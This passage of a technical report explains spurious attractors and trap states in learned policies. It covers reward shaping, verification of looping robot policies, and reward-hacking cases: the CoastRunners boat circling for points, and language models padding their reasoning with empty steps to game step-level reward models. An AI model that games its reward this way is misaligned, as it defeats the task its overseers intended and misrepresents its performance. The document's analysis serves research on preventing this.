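# Spurious attractors and trap states in learned policies

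## How a trained policy can get stuck

In machine learning, a spurious attractor is a condition that a trained system drifts into and stays in, although its designers never intended it. For example, a robot arm may halt halfway to the object it should pick up, a simulated vehicle may drive in circles, or a software agent may issue the same command over and over. The system's own rule for choosing actions keeps it there, even though it is still running and nothing has broken in the ordinary sense. The term comes from the study of Hopfield networks, which are models of associative memory that settle into stored patterns. In these networks, a spurious attractor is a resting point that matches none of the stored patterns (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025, *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*).

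Most of the terms for such cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. The machine is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. The state describes the situation at one moment. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives location, speed and direction as examples of states, and braking or rotating a robot arm as typical actions. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its next action. After each action the environment returns a single number, called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

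Later rewards count for less. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) defines the total, or return, as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps reduces a reward to about 37% of its undiscounted value. Training is usually divided into episodes, each of which starts afresh and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

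### The closed loop

Once training stops, the policy no longer changes, and the agent and its environment together form a dynamical system: a rule that turns each state into the next. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, who call unintended attractors "trap" states, write it as

s(k+1) = T(s(k), π(s(k)))

Here s(k) is the state at step k, π is the policy, and T is the environment's transition function, which gives the next state for any state and action. The policy takes the state as input and outputs an action, the action changes the state, and the new state goes back into the policy. Engineers call this a closed loop, and the map from each state to the next is the closed-loop dynamics. Reward shaped π during training but does not appear in the equation, so it has no further effect on where a run goes.

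Suppose a small robot in a six-cell corridor has to reach a charging dock in cell 6. It can step left or right, but a step left from cell 1 drops it into a pit with walls too high to climb. Training has produced the following slightly wrong policy.

| Cell | Action under the policy | Next cell | Where the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | any | Pit | in the pit |
| 1 | right | 2 | back and forth between 1 and 2 |
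| 2 | left | 1 | back and forth between 1 and 2 |
| 3 | left | 2 | back and forth between 1 and 2 |
| 4 | right | 5 | at the dock |
| 5 | right | 6 | at the dock |
| 6 (dock) | stay | 6 | at the dock |

Cell 6, the dock, is a fixed point, a state that leads to itself. Cells 1 and 2 form a cycle of length two. Both are attractors, because runs that start nearby enter them and stay. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end there. The dock's basin is cells 4, 5 and 6, and the cycle's is cells 1, 2 and 3. The pit is also a fixed point, but no other cell leads into it under this policy, so it attracts nothing. The boundary between the two basins lies between cells 3 and 4, so two robots that start one step apart in those cells end up in different attractors.

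The robot must eventually enter a cycle. The corridor has seven states, and a run of seven steps makes eight visits, counting the start, so at least one state must come up twice (the pigeonhole principle). The policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same action in the same state, and the corridor always responds in the same way. Whatever followed the first visit to the repeated state therefore also follows the second, and the run repeats forever. The same argument holds for any deterministic policy in any deterministic world with finitely many states, if a fixed point counts as a cycle of length one. Pardo and colleagues treat the end of an episode as entry into a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward, so successful runs also end in a cycle, and the open question is which cycle a run reaches.

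Real robots have positions and speeds that vary continuously, so the counting argument gives no useful time limit for them. Eight 32-bit numbers already allow about 10⁷⁷ states. *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) gets around this by dividing a continuous state space into regions and recording which regions lead to which. In one of its small examples, with eight regions, every run that starts in regions 0–3 settles in regions 1 and 2, every run that starts in regions 5–7 settles in regions 5 and 6, and a run that starts in region 4 may go either way. Each region covers many exact states, so the boundary of a basin can pass through it.

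Whether an attractor is spurious depends on the task. Standing still is a fault only if the agent should, and could, have gone on. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with two goals worth 50 and 20 points, a penalty of 1 for each move, and only three steps per episode. The best policy in this grid stands still when too little time remains to reach a goal.

### Traps, dead ends and slow runs

The robot in cell 2 could reach the dock by walking right four times, but its policy never makes it do so. Cell 2 is therefore a trap state, meaning a state from which the policy never reaches the goal although some other sequence of actions would. Cell 3 is also a trap state, even though the robot passes through it only once on its way to the cycle. The pit is a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Better training can remove a trap state, but the only remedies for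 a dead end are to stay out of it or to change the environment.

Counting the steps to the goal makes the difference exact. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that in a dead end this count is infinite even for the best possible policy, which stops some planning algorithms from converging unless the programmer caps the count at a fixed penalty. In a trap, the count is infinite for the current policy but finite for the best one. A slow run has a large but finite count under the current policy, so it can look like a trap for a long time. In a deterministic world, an observer who sees the full state cannot be sure that a run is stuck until a state repeats exactly, which proves that the run will never leave its cycle.

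The literature uses the word "trap" in different ways. *TW-CRL* (2025), which presents a method for learning rewards from demonstrations, defines a trap state as one from which every action leads to another trap state. This report calls that a dead end, and the "trap with no exit" in one of Pardo and colleagues' examples is also a dead end. The word matters less than whether a different policy could still get out.

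*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes a trap and a dead end, both in old video games. In *Tennis*, random play early in training loses far more points than it wins, so agents learn to do nothing and never serve. This is a trap because the agent could serve at any moment. In *BattleZone*, an emulator bug could freeze the game so that more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. This was very likely a dead end, though random actions cannot prove that no way out exists.

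An agent can also be in a dead end while it is still moving and choosing actions. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses a small grid world in which an agent can wander through a region of states where failure is already certain. Its method learns from experience how bad each state is and flags those that look hopeless. The states next to a dead end deserve the most attention because they may be the last ones from which the agent can avoid it.

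### What randomness and memory change

The loop so far has been deterministic. Suppose instead that at each step the agent has a chance q of leaving the place where it is stuck, independent of earlier steps. In a strict trap, q = 0. If q is greater than 0, the expected wait W satisfies W = 1 + (1 − q)W, because the agent always takes one step and, with probability 1 − q, is still stuck and faces the same expected wait. Hence W = 1/q. With q = 0.01, the average wait is 100 steps, though about 37% of runs are still stuck after 100. With q equal to one in a million, a robot that acts ten times a second waits 28 hours on average, so a user would think it was permanently stuck.

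*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that isolates the effect. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must choose the correct label from ten. If it guesses correctly, the episode ends. If it guesses wrong, it loses a point and sees the same picture again. The researchers trained a standard algorithm, DQN, on 10,000 pictures and then tested it on new ones. The resulting policy either labeled a new picture correctly on the first guess or repeated the same wrong label at every later step. In the terms above, the picture is the state, a wrong guess leaves it unchanged, and the policy is stuck at a fixed point even though the correct label is still available. Training gave the policy no reason to vary its guesses, because the best guess for a picture with a known label is always the same.

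Either of two small changes let the policy escape. One variant guessed at random after a first mistake, which makes q one in ten and the expected wait ten guesses. The other never tried the same label twice. All three versions did equally well on the training pictures, but both variants beat the original on new ones.

Ghosh and colleagues also show that the best policy for an agent without memory is to guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's likelihood. If a picture has a 90% chance of being a shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat, an agent that always guesses "shirt" never finishes in one case out of ten. Under the square-root rule, the agent guesses "shirt" three times in four and "coat" one time in four, and needs 1.6 guesses on average, compared with 1.1 for an agent that eliminates labels it has already tried.

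Memory helps an agent avoid getting stuck only because it is part of the state. After a wrong guess, the picture stays the same but the list of rejected labels grows, so the full state, picture plus list, does not repeat as the list grows. Someone tracking only the picture would mistake this for a fixed point. The pigeonhole argument still applies to the full state. If the world has N states and the agent's memory has M, there are N × M combined states, and a deterministic run must eventually repeat one. Limited perception, by contrast, can cause an agent to get stuck. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) gives a small maze in which the agent perceives only its immediate surroundings, so different places look alike and receive the same action. Every deterministic policy without memory fails there, and the best memoryless policy is randomized.

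Adding a little noise doesn't always fix a policy that is stuck in a cycle. Suppose the robot in the corridor has a 10% chance at each step of moving opposite to the prescribed direction. To get from cell 2 to cell 4, it needs two such slips in a row, while a single slip in cell 1 sends it into the pit. The noise does break the cycle, but starting from cell 2, the robot reaches cell 4 in only 10% of runs and falls into the pit in the rest. Ghosh and colleagues prove a more general result: a policy whose randomness ignores what the agent is unsure about can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

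### How time limits and averages hide traps

Most experiments limit the length of a run. Ghosh and colleagues stopped their guessing game after 20 steps because some runs would otherwise never end. The average score of a policy that gets stuck therefore depends on the limit as well as on the policy. Suppose each wrong guess scores −1. With a limit of 20 steps, a policy that names 90% of pictures correctly on the first guess and gets stuck on the rest averages −2, the same as a policy that always makes exactly two mistakes and then succeeds. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the first policy averages −100 and the second still averages −2.

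Time limits can also reward behaviour that would fail a moment later. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper that could sense the remaining time, and it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining distance and falling only after scoring had stopped. If the hopper is meant to keep going, the learner must not assume that rewards end at the time limit. Pardo and colleagues therefore add an estimate of future rewards whenever the time limit, rather than a fall, ends an episode. With this correction, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million.

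An accurate success rate can still mislead someone who plans to use the policy many times. If a policy gets stuck on 2% of tasks and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one stall in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. That chance passes one half at 35 tasks. Reducing the risk over 100 tasks to 5% would require a stall rate of about one in 1,950. A stall is also worse than an ordinary mistake because it lasts until somebody notices and steps in.

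Independence is a strong assumption here. If the policy and environment are deterministic, the 2% is the share of starting states that lie in the wrong basin. A hundred tasks from the same starting state then either all succeed or all stall, and repeating a test that starts outside that basin will never reveal the problem.

For Atari games, Toromanoff and colleagues propose dropping the usual limit of 5 or 30 minutes of play and stopping a run only after five minutes without any reward, with 100 hours as a practical ceiling. This rule catches the frozen *BattleZone* game and the player who never serves without cutting short long, successful games, but it doesn't detect a loop that keeps earning reward.

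## The racing boat that circled for points

The best-known loop that keeps earning reward comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained to play it. Most people think the aim is to finish fast and, if possible, ahead of the others, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

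The trained agent did not finish the race. It found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear some time after a boat knocks them over, and it turned in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

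The circle is a limit cycle, a closed sequence of states that nearby runs approach, and it is spurious because the designers wanted the boat to finish the race. OpenAI did not map its basin of attraction, but the agent kept scoring despite fires and collisions, which suggests that a boat knocked off the circle soon returned to it.

The robot in the corridor got stuck because its policy was slightly wrong, and more training on the same reward would have helped it. The boat's policy, by contrast, already scored very well on the reward that trained it, so more training would only have made it better at circling. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose. The AI Incident Database records the case as *Incident 65* and classes it as a problem of specification rather than robustness. OpenAI's post covers a single game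 and doesn't give the learning algorithm or the number of runs, so it can't show how often such loops arise.

### When a loop beats finishing

Suppose a loop takes L steps and pays r each time the agent completes it. The first payment arrives after L steps and is worth rγ^L at the start, where γ is the discount factor. The second is worth rγ^(2L), and so on. An endless loop is therefore worth

rγ^L + rγ^(2L) + rγ^(3L) + … = rγ^L / (1 − γ^L)

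Finishing after T steps for a single reward R is worth γ^T·R. (Both expressions discount by one step more than the return defined earlier, which does not affect the comparison.) The loop is the better choice whenever

rγ^L / (1 − γ^L) > γ^T·R

Suppose a 10-step loop earns 1 point per lap, the finish is 50 steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Circling forever is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 9.46 points. Each point at the finish is worth γ⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the reward for finishing must exceed 9.46/0.605, or about 15.6 points, to make finishing better than circling. With a reward of 10 points, ten times what one lap earns, the best policy is still to circle forever.

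Changing the discount factor does not reliably help, as the same example shows.

| γ | Value of the endless loop | Value of one point at the finish | The finish must pay more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.005 | 104 |
| 0.978 | 4.01 | 0.329 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 9.46 | 0.605 | 15.6 |
| 0.999 | 99.5 | 0.951 | 105 |

The finish reward needed to outweigh circling is lowest at about γ = 0.978. It rises as γ approaches 1 because the agent gives nearly full weight to hundreds of future laps. It also rises as γ falls, because an agent with a low γ gives almost no weight to a finish 50 steps away, while the next lap is only ten steps away.

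An agent could also circle for n laps and then finish. This plan is worth (1 − γ^(nL)) times the value of circling forever plus γ^(nL) times the value of finishing at once. That is a weighted average of the two, so it never beats the better one, and the best policy either circles forever or finishes at once. But with a time limit of 1,000 steps and no discounting, the best plan is to circle 95 times and use the last 50 steps to finish. Only an agent that can sense the remaining time can carry out this plan.

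The agent may not learn to finish the race even if the finish reward R is large enough. Training adjusts the policy according to rewards the agent has received, so R has no influence until the agent has reached the finish at least once. Random early play is more likely to find a ten-step loop than a finish 50 steps away.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers often try to solve that last problem by adding small rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. These rewards can create a loop that the original task did not have. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned a reward whenever it rode towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away. By their own account, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance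 under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each lap added to the agent's total reward because it earned some while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a different version of the story, in which a reward for balancing causes the problem. They also describe a robot soccer player that earns a reward for getting the ball. It "vibrates", touching the ball repeatedly, and never tries to score.

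Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right. A step to the right then earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains a point. Without discounting, an agent that shuttles back and forth for long enough earns more than the 100 points at the goal.

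Subtracting 3 points for each step left removes the profit. A step right still yields +2, but a step left now yields −4, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Why differences cannot pay for a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer first assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the negative of its distance from the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

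F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes. After N steps, only γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains, whatever path the agent took from the first state to the last.

Without discounting, a loop that returns to its starting state adds no extra reward. With discounting, a single lap of L steps adds −(1 − γ^L)Φ(s₀), which is positive when the potential is negative, so one lap can look worthwhile. But all the laps of an endless loop together add −Φ(s₀), the same amount as a run that ends in a state with potential zero. The extra reward therefore doesn't affect the choice between looping and finishing.

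Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of every policy from state s by Φ(s), so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace several known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that lack this form.

When episodes end, shaping can make an agent prefer a worse final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, whose rewards are 0 and 100. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the shaped rewards for entering them from a state with potential zero are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the state with zero reward for any γ above about 0.1. The leftover term γ^N·Φ(s_N) causes this because the agent's actions determine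 where the episode ends. Grześ removes the term by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

The theorem allows any potential, but some speed up learning more than others. Ng and colleagues used a grid world in which each step subtracts 1 point and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. A step towards the goal therefore gains roughly 0.8 squares on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which estimates the score still to come. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, shows that starting these estimates at values based on the potential leads to the same updates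 throughout training as adding the shaping reward, so a good potential helps in the same way as good initial estimates.

### What shaping cannot repair

Because potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, it also preserves a bad ranking. In the example with a 10-point finish, the endless loop is worth 9.46 and finishing is worth 6.05. Any potential shifts both values by the same amount, so the loop stays ahead by 3.4 points. The bicycle circled because of a reward its trainers had added, so they could have fixed the problem by rewriting that reward as a difference in potential. In *CoastRunners*, the points for the targets were the task reward itself, so no potential would have made the boat finish.

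The remedy is a different task reward or a source of guidance other than reward. OpenAI suggested three approaches. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to complete the course. People could judge some of the agent's episodes, and OpenAI speculated that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI's post includes no test of these approaches on *CoastRunners*. OpenAI also warned that the third could transfer wrong lessons between settings. An agent that had learned from racing games that driving off the road does little harm might assume the same where the stakes are higher.

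Sometimes the designer can change how points are awarded. If each target gave points only once, the agent could score from at most three targets in the lagoon and would have to move on to earn more. This works for any reward that an agent can collect a limited number of times, but the designer has to notice or suspect the loop before the final training run.

### Language models that pad their reasoning

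The mistake in the bicycle example has recurred in training language models, with steps of written reasoning in place of movements. Developers often train a model on math problems by rewarding correct final answers. Since that reward comes only at the end, some also use a process reward model, a second neural network that scores each step of the solution. The obvious way to use these scores is to add them up.

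Gao, Xu and colleagues tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), using a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. It then produced steps of a single word or an emoji, and the total reward reached 146.42.

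The scores lie between 0 and 1, so even a worthless step adds to the reward. The researchers gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. Six empty steps that score 0.9 each therefore add 5.4, more than the 5 for solving the problem. This is the loop-versus-finish comparison with L = 1, and the reward for finishing is far too small.

To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues padded ordinary solutions with nonsense steps or by repeating a step from the middle. The padded versions had higher summed scores. Some kinds of repetition could still score higher than the original solution under two common countermeasures, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the scores by the number of steps.

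Their own repair, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The step rewards from any step onwards therefore add up to that step's score, however many steps follow. A second repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step gets a negative reward if it scores below the threshold and no reward otherwise.

| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH |
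|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer + summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the end of the first pass through the training data, because performance fell in later passes. Summing the scores left the model far worse than no training at all. Delta removed this loss but scored only a tenth of a percentage point above the plain reward for correct answers. Clip and Delta together gained 0.86 points. On one of the larger models, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, the combination scored 76.00%, compared with 76.42% for the plain reward.

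Delta resembles potential-based shaping but isn't identical to it. Under the theorem, the extra reward depends only on the starting state, whereas Delta's extra reward adds up to the score of the first step. The model writes that step, so the extra reward can still influence what it does. The influence is small because the score is at most 1 and a correct answer is worth 5. More importantly, the influence doesn't grow with the length of the solution.

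In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also blamed the summing of step scores. They used the minimum instead, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. If the worst step scores 0.5, ten extra steps at 0.9 add 9 points to the sum and nothing to the minimum. In one of their training examples, using the sum made the opening steps, which discussed how to approach the problem, more likely and the later, faulty attempts to solve it less likely. If this continues, the model ends up only planning. Training with the sum collapsed almost at once, whereas training with the minimum matched the results of training on correct answers in about 30% as many training steps.

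But the researchers also found a failure that no way of combining step scores can fix. The program that checked final answers sometimes accepted long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and these false positives made training collapse within five updates. The task reward itself reinforced repetition, as it did in *CoastRunners*.

### Later work on step rewards

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes the problem more generally as a structural bias of summed rewards, in which a model can make up for wrong steps with a few high-scoring ones. *HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller to choose a language model's next action, such as checking or revising its work. The paper shows that rewarding such actions directly may favour unnecessary ones, and its experiments reward only the quality of the final result.

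A language model's state is the whole text so far, which grows with every step and so never repeats exactly. A padded solution repeats the same kind of step instead. The shaping theorem still applies, because the sum telescopes whether or not a state recurs. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the version needed here, in which potentials may depend on the entire history and the final potential is zero. *SHAPE* (2026) builds step rewards for reasoning from differences in potential and makes the discount depend on each segment's length to reduce the amount of text.

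In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) train agents that use tools to work through a series of images. They measure progress as the share of subgoals that a checking program has verified. They show that a reward based only on the progress before and after each step sums to exactly zero over every closed loop if and only if it equals h(after) − h(before) for some function h.

The proof uses three loops, and the total reward around each must be zero. Let F(x, y) be the reward when progress moves from x to y, and let h(x) = F(0, x). Staying at 0 gives F(0, 0) = 0. Going from 0 to x and back gives F(x, 0) = −h(x). Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, so F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

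A reward equal to the current level of progress at every step fails this test, and it can give an agent more for stopping short of the goal than for reaching it. Suppose a task lasts ten steps and has five equally weighted subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer. An agent that completes the first four in the first step and then waits gets 0.8 ten times, or 8 points. An agent that makes steady progress and answers at the last step gets 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1, or 5.5. With a difference reward, the waiting agent gets 0.8 and the one that answers gets 1.

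Chen and colleagues compared the two rewards on 500 tasks, using a small vision-language model. The agent completed 25.8% of tasks with every subgoal verified under the difference reward and 22.6% under the cumulative reward, a gain of 3.2 points (95% interval 1.0 to 5.6). An agent that received only penalties for errors completed 23.8%, so the cumulative reward appears to have been slightly worse than no progress reward at all. The effect is much smaller than the collapse that Gao and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that the checking program verifies subgoals against recorded evidence, which leaves less room for empty steps than a neural network's scores do.

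### Penalising repetition

Another approach keeps the reward that encourages the loop and adds a penalty for repetition. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) does this with agents that learn the opening of the video game *Pokémon Red*: leaving the player's house, finding tall grass and winning a first battle. Early agents paced between two tiles because they received a small reward for movement, listed in the paper as 0.2 times the distance moved. If one tile counts as a distance of 1, pacing forever would earn about 200 points at the paper's discount factor of 0.999, ten times the reward for entering tall grass. Episodes had step limits, so no agent could collect the full amount, but agents still had a clear incentive to pace.

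Three kinds of penalty discouraged the pacing. The agent lost a little reward when it had visited a tile more than three times in an episode, and more after five visits. It also lost reward when its last 20 actions formed a repetitive pattern, such as alternating between two buttons, and when it kept returning to within a small radius of an earlier position. Separate penalties discouraged pressing the same button many times in a row.

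Mudireddy and Patibandla counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times or if the pattern detector fired more than 20 times. In samples of 1,000 training episodes, 41.2% were loops without the anti-loop system, compared with 4.7% with it.

That is a large drop, but the measure counts almost exactly the behavior the penalties target, so it shows that the agents responded to the penalties, not that they played better. The agents eventually left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won about half of their battles. There are no matching figures for agents trained without the penalties, so we can't tell how much of this success came from the penalties.

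The shaping theorem also doesn't cover a penalty of this kind. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about stagnation penalties, which are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In *Pokémon Red* the designers wanted to change the best policy, since the old reward favoured pacing. But the penalty can also change the ranking among useful policies, especially when the agent has to retrace its steps to leave a dead end, or fetch an item and return through the same corridor.

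Whether a penalty can stop the loop without making the goal not worth reaching depends on the task. Suppose each lap of a loop earns a reward r and incurs a penalty p, while the route to the goal earns R but includes m revisits that each incur the same penalty. Ignoring discounting, the loop has a negative net reward when p is greater than r, and the route to the goal has a positive net reward only when p is less than R/m. Both conditions can hold only if m is less than R/r. With r = 1 and R = 20, no penalty meets both conditions if the route needs 20 or more penalised revisits.

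Mudireddy and Patibandla found a related limit in the *PokeRL* trials. Large penalties for loops and repeated buttons made training collapse, so they reduced the penalties by a factor of ten, to between 0.02 and 0.2 points. At that size, the penalties for a few necessary revisits were small compared with the 10 points for entering a new area. The task was also easy in this respect, because the opening of the game requires little backtracking. A longer stretch, in which the player crosses the same town many times, would be a harder test.

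Part of the difficulty is that the agent receives a map of the tiles it has visited but not how often it visited them, so two situations that look identical to the policy can carry different penalties. The map still helped. In a separate comparison over 300,000 training steps, agents with the map covered 41% of the starting town, against 12% for agents without it, and made fewer repeat visits per tile. Like the list of rejected labels in the clothing experiment, the map gives the agent a memory, which lets it avoid tiles it has visited without a penalty for every return.

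A potential can make the same distinction between a wasted return and a useful one if it measures progress through the task and not just position. In a second grid world from Ng and colleagues, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state records which flags it holds. The potential rises by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole journey with each flag, so crossing an old square on the way to the next flag brings no special penalty. A penalty based on visits to each square would apply to that crossing just as it would to a lap of the lagoon.

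## The wheeled robot that turned left and right forever

An agent can also get trapped in a loop that loses reward each time it goes around. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) reports such loops in policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot has to reach a target without hitting anything, but it has no map and senses only its immediate surroundings. With many of the policies, it could reach a spot where it would keep turning left and right forever.

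Each policy takes nine numbers as input. Seven are distances to the nearest obstacle, which a laser scanner (lidar) measures in directions 30° apart, from directly left to directly right. The other two are the distance and direction to the target. The policy chooses one of three actions: drive forward, turn left by 30° or turn right by 30°. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, which is tiny by current standards.

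Amir and colleagues trained these policies with three common algorithms. DDQN, a variant of the DQN algorithm from the clothing experiment, estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Reinforce makes an action more likely if a high total reward follows it. PPO works similarly but limits how far each update can change the policy. The researchers wanted a way to choose among policies that all looked good, so they kept 780 policies, 260 per algorithm, that had each reached the target in at least 96% of their training runs.

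### Searching all sensor readings at once

Testing a policy from some starting points can miss others where it fails. A neural-network verifier instead searches every input in a given range. It takes the trained network, a precondition that limits the inputs, and a postcondition on the output, which is the negation of what the designer wants. If some input meets both conditions, the verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) and that input. If it returns UNSAT, no such input exists, and the network behaves as the designer wants throughout the range.

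*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which a small network should always output less than 40 when neither of its two inputs is negative. The condition on the inputs is the precondition, and the negated postcondition is that the output is at least 40. The verifier returns SAT with the inputs 2 and 3, for which the output is 48.

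The verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because each neuron passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once the verifier has fixed which neurons are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. But the number of on-off patterns doubles with every neuron, so a network with 32 neurons has about 4.3 billion. Verifiers rule out most patterns in large groups, but in the worst case the computation required still grows exponentially with the size of the network, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes.

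### How to describe a loop to a verifier

The survey separates checks of a single decision, such as whether the robot ever drives at an obstacle straight ahead, from checks that span several steps. A loop spans several steps, so the query has to contain k copies of the network, one for each call.

For left-right alternation, k is 2. The verifier searches for two sets of readings, x₁ and x₂, such that the policy turns left on x₁ and right on x₂, and the robot senses x₂ after turning left from x₁. Turning right then returns the readings to x₁. Because the policy is deterministic and has no memory, it turns left again, and the robot keeps alternating as long as its surroundings don't change.

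x₂ must follow from x₁, because otherwise the verifier could pair two readings from different places. This is easiest to see on a clock face, whose hours are also 30° apart. Suppose the robot faces 12 o'clock.

| Call | Robot faces | Directions it senses | Action in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9, 10, 11, 12, 1, 2, 3 | left |
| 2 | 11 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 1, 2 | right |
| Next step | 12 | 9, 10, 11, 12, 1, 2, 3 | left again |

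Six of the seven distances in x₂ are copied from x₁ and shifted by one sensor. Only the distance at 8 o'clock is new. The target stays at the same distance, and its direction shifts by 30°. With this sliding window, the search covers only ten numbers: eight obstacle distances and the target's distance and direction.

A robot that keeps turning the same way faces its original direction again after twelve turns, so the query for a full turn needs k = 12. This query adds only four distances, one for each clock-face direction not yet included, but it contains twelve copies of the network. That raises the number of neurons from 64 to 384 and the number of on-off patterns from about 10¹⁹ to more than 10¹¹⁵.

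### What the search found

Alternating loops turned out to be the rule among these policies.

| Training algorithm | Policies | Policies with an alternating loop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 100% |
| Reinforce | 260 | 145 | 56% |
| PPO | 260 | 214 | 82% |

That makes 619 of 780 policies, or 79%, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training. The verifier also found policies that turn in full circles. Some searches timed out before determining whether the policy has a cycle, so the number of cycles found is only a lower bound.

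Amir and colleagues ran six checks on each policy: one for alternating left and right turns, two for full turns (one in each direction), and three for collisions (one per action). Only two policies passed all six, both trained with PPO. Reinforce produced the fewest alternating loops, but none of its policies passed every check.

One way to look for a loop with less computation is to start from some reading and adjust it little by little, following the network's gradients, until it triggers the unwanted actions. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes the verifier that found these loops, reports that the verifier detected loops where gradient-based methods found none. A failed gradient search also doesn't rule out the loop, whereas an UNSAT answer from the verifier does.

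The researchers then ran policies that had failed the checks on a physical Turtlebot and saw the unwanted behaviour there too. They report no counts, so the trials show that the problem occurs outside the simulator, but not how often.

### Why the loop is not reward hacking

The boat in *CoastRunners* circled because circling paid. The Turtlebot's reward for an ordinary step is

3 × (previous distance to target − new distance to target) − 0.001

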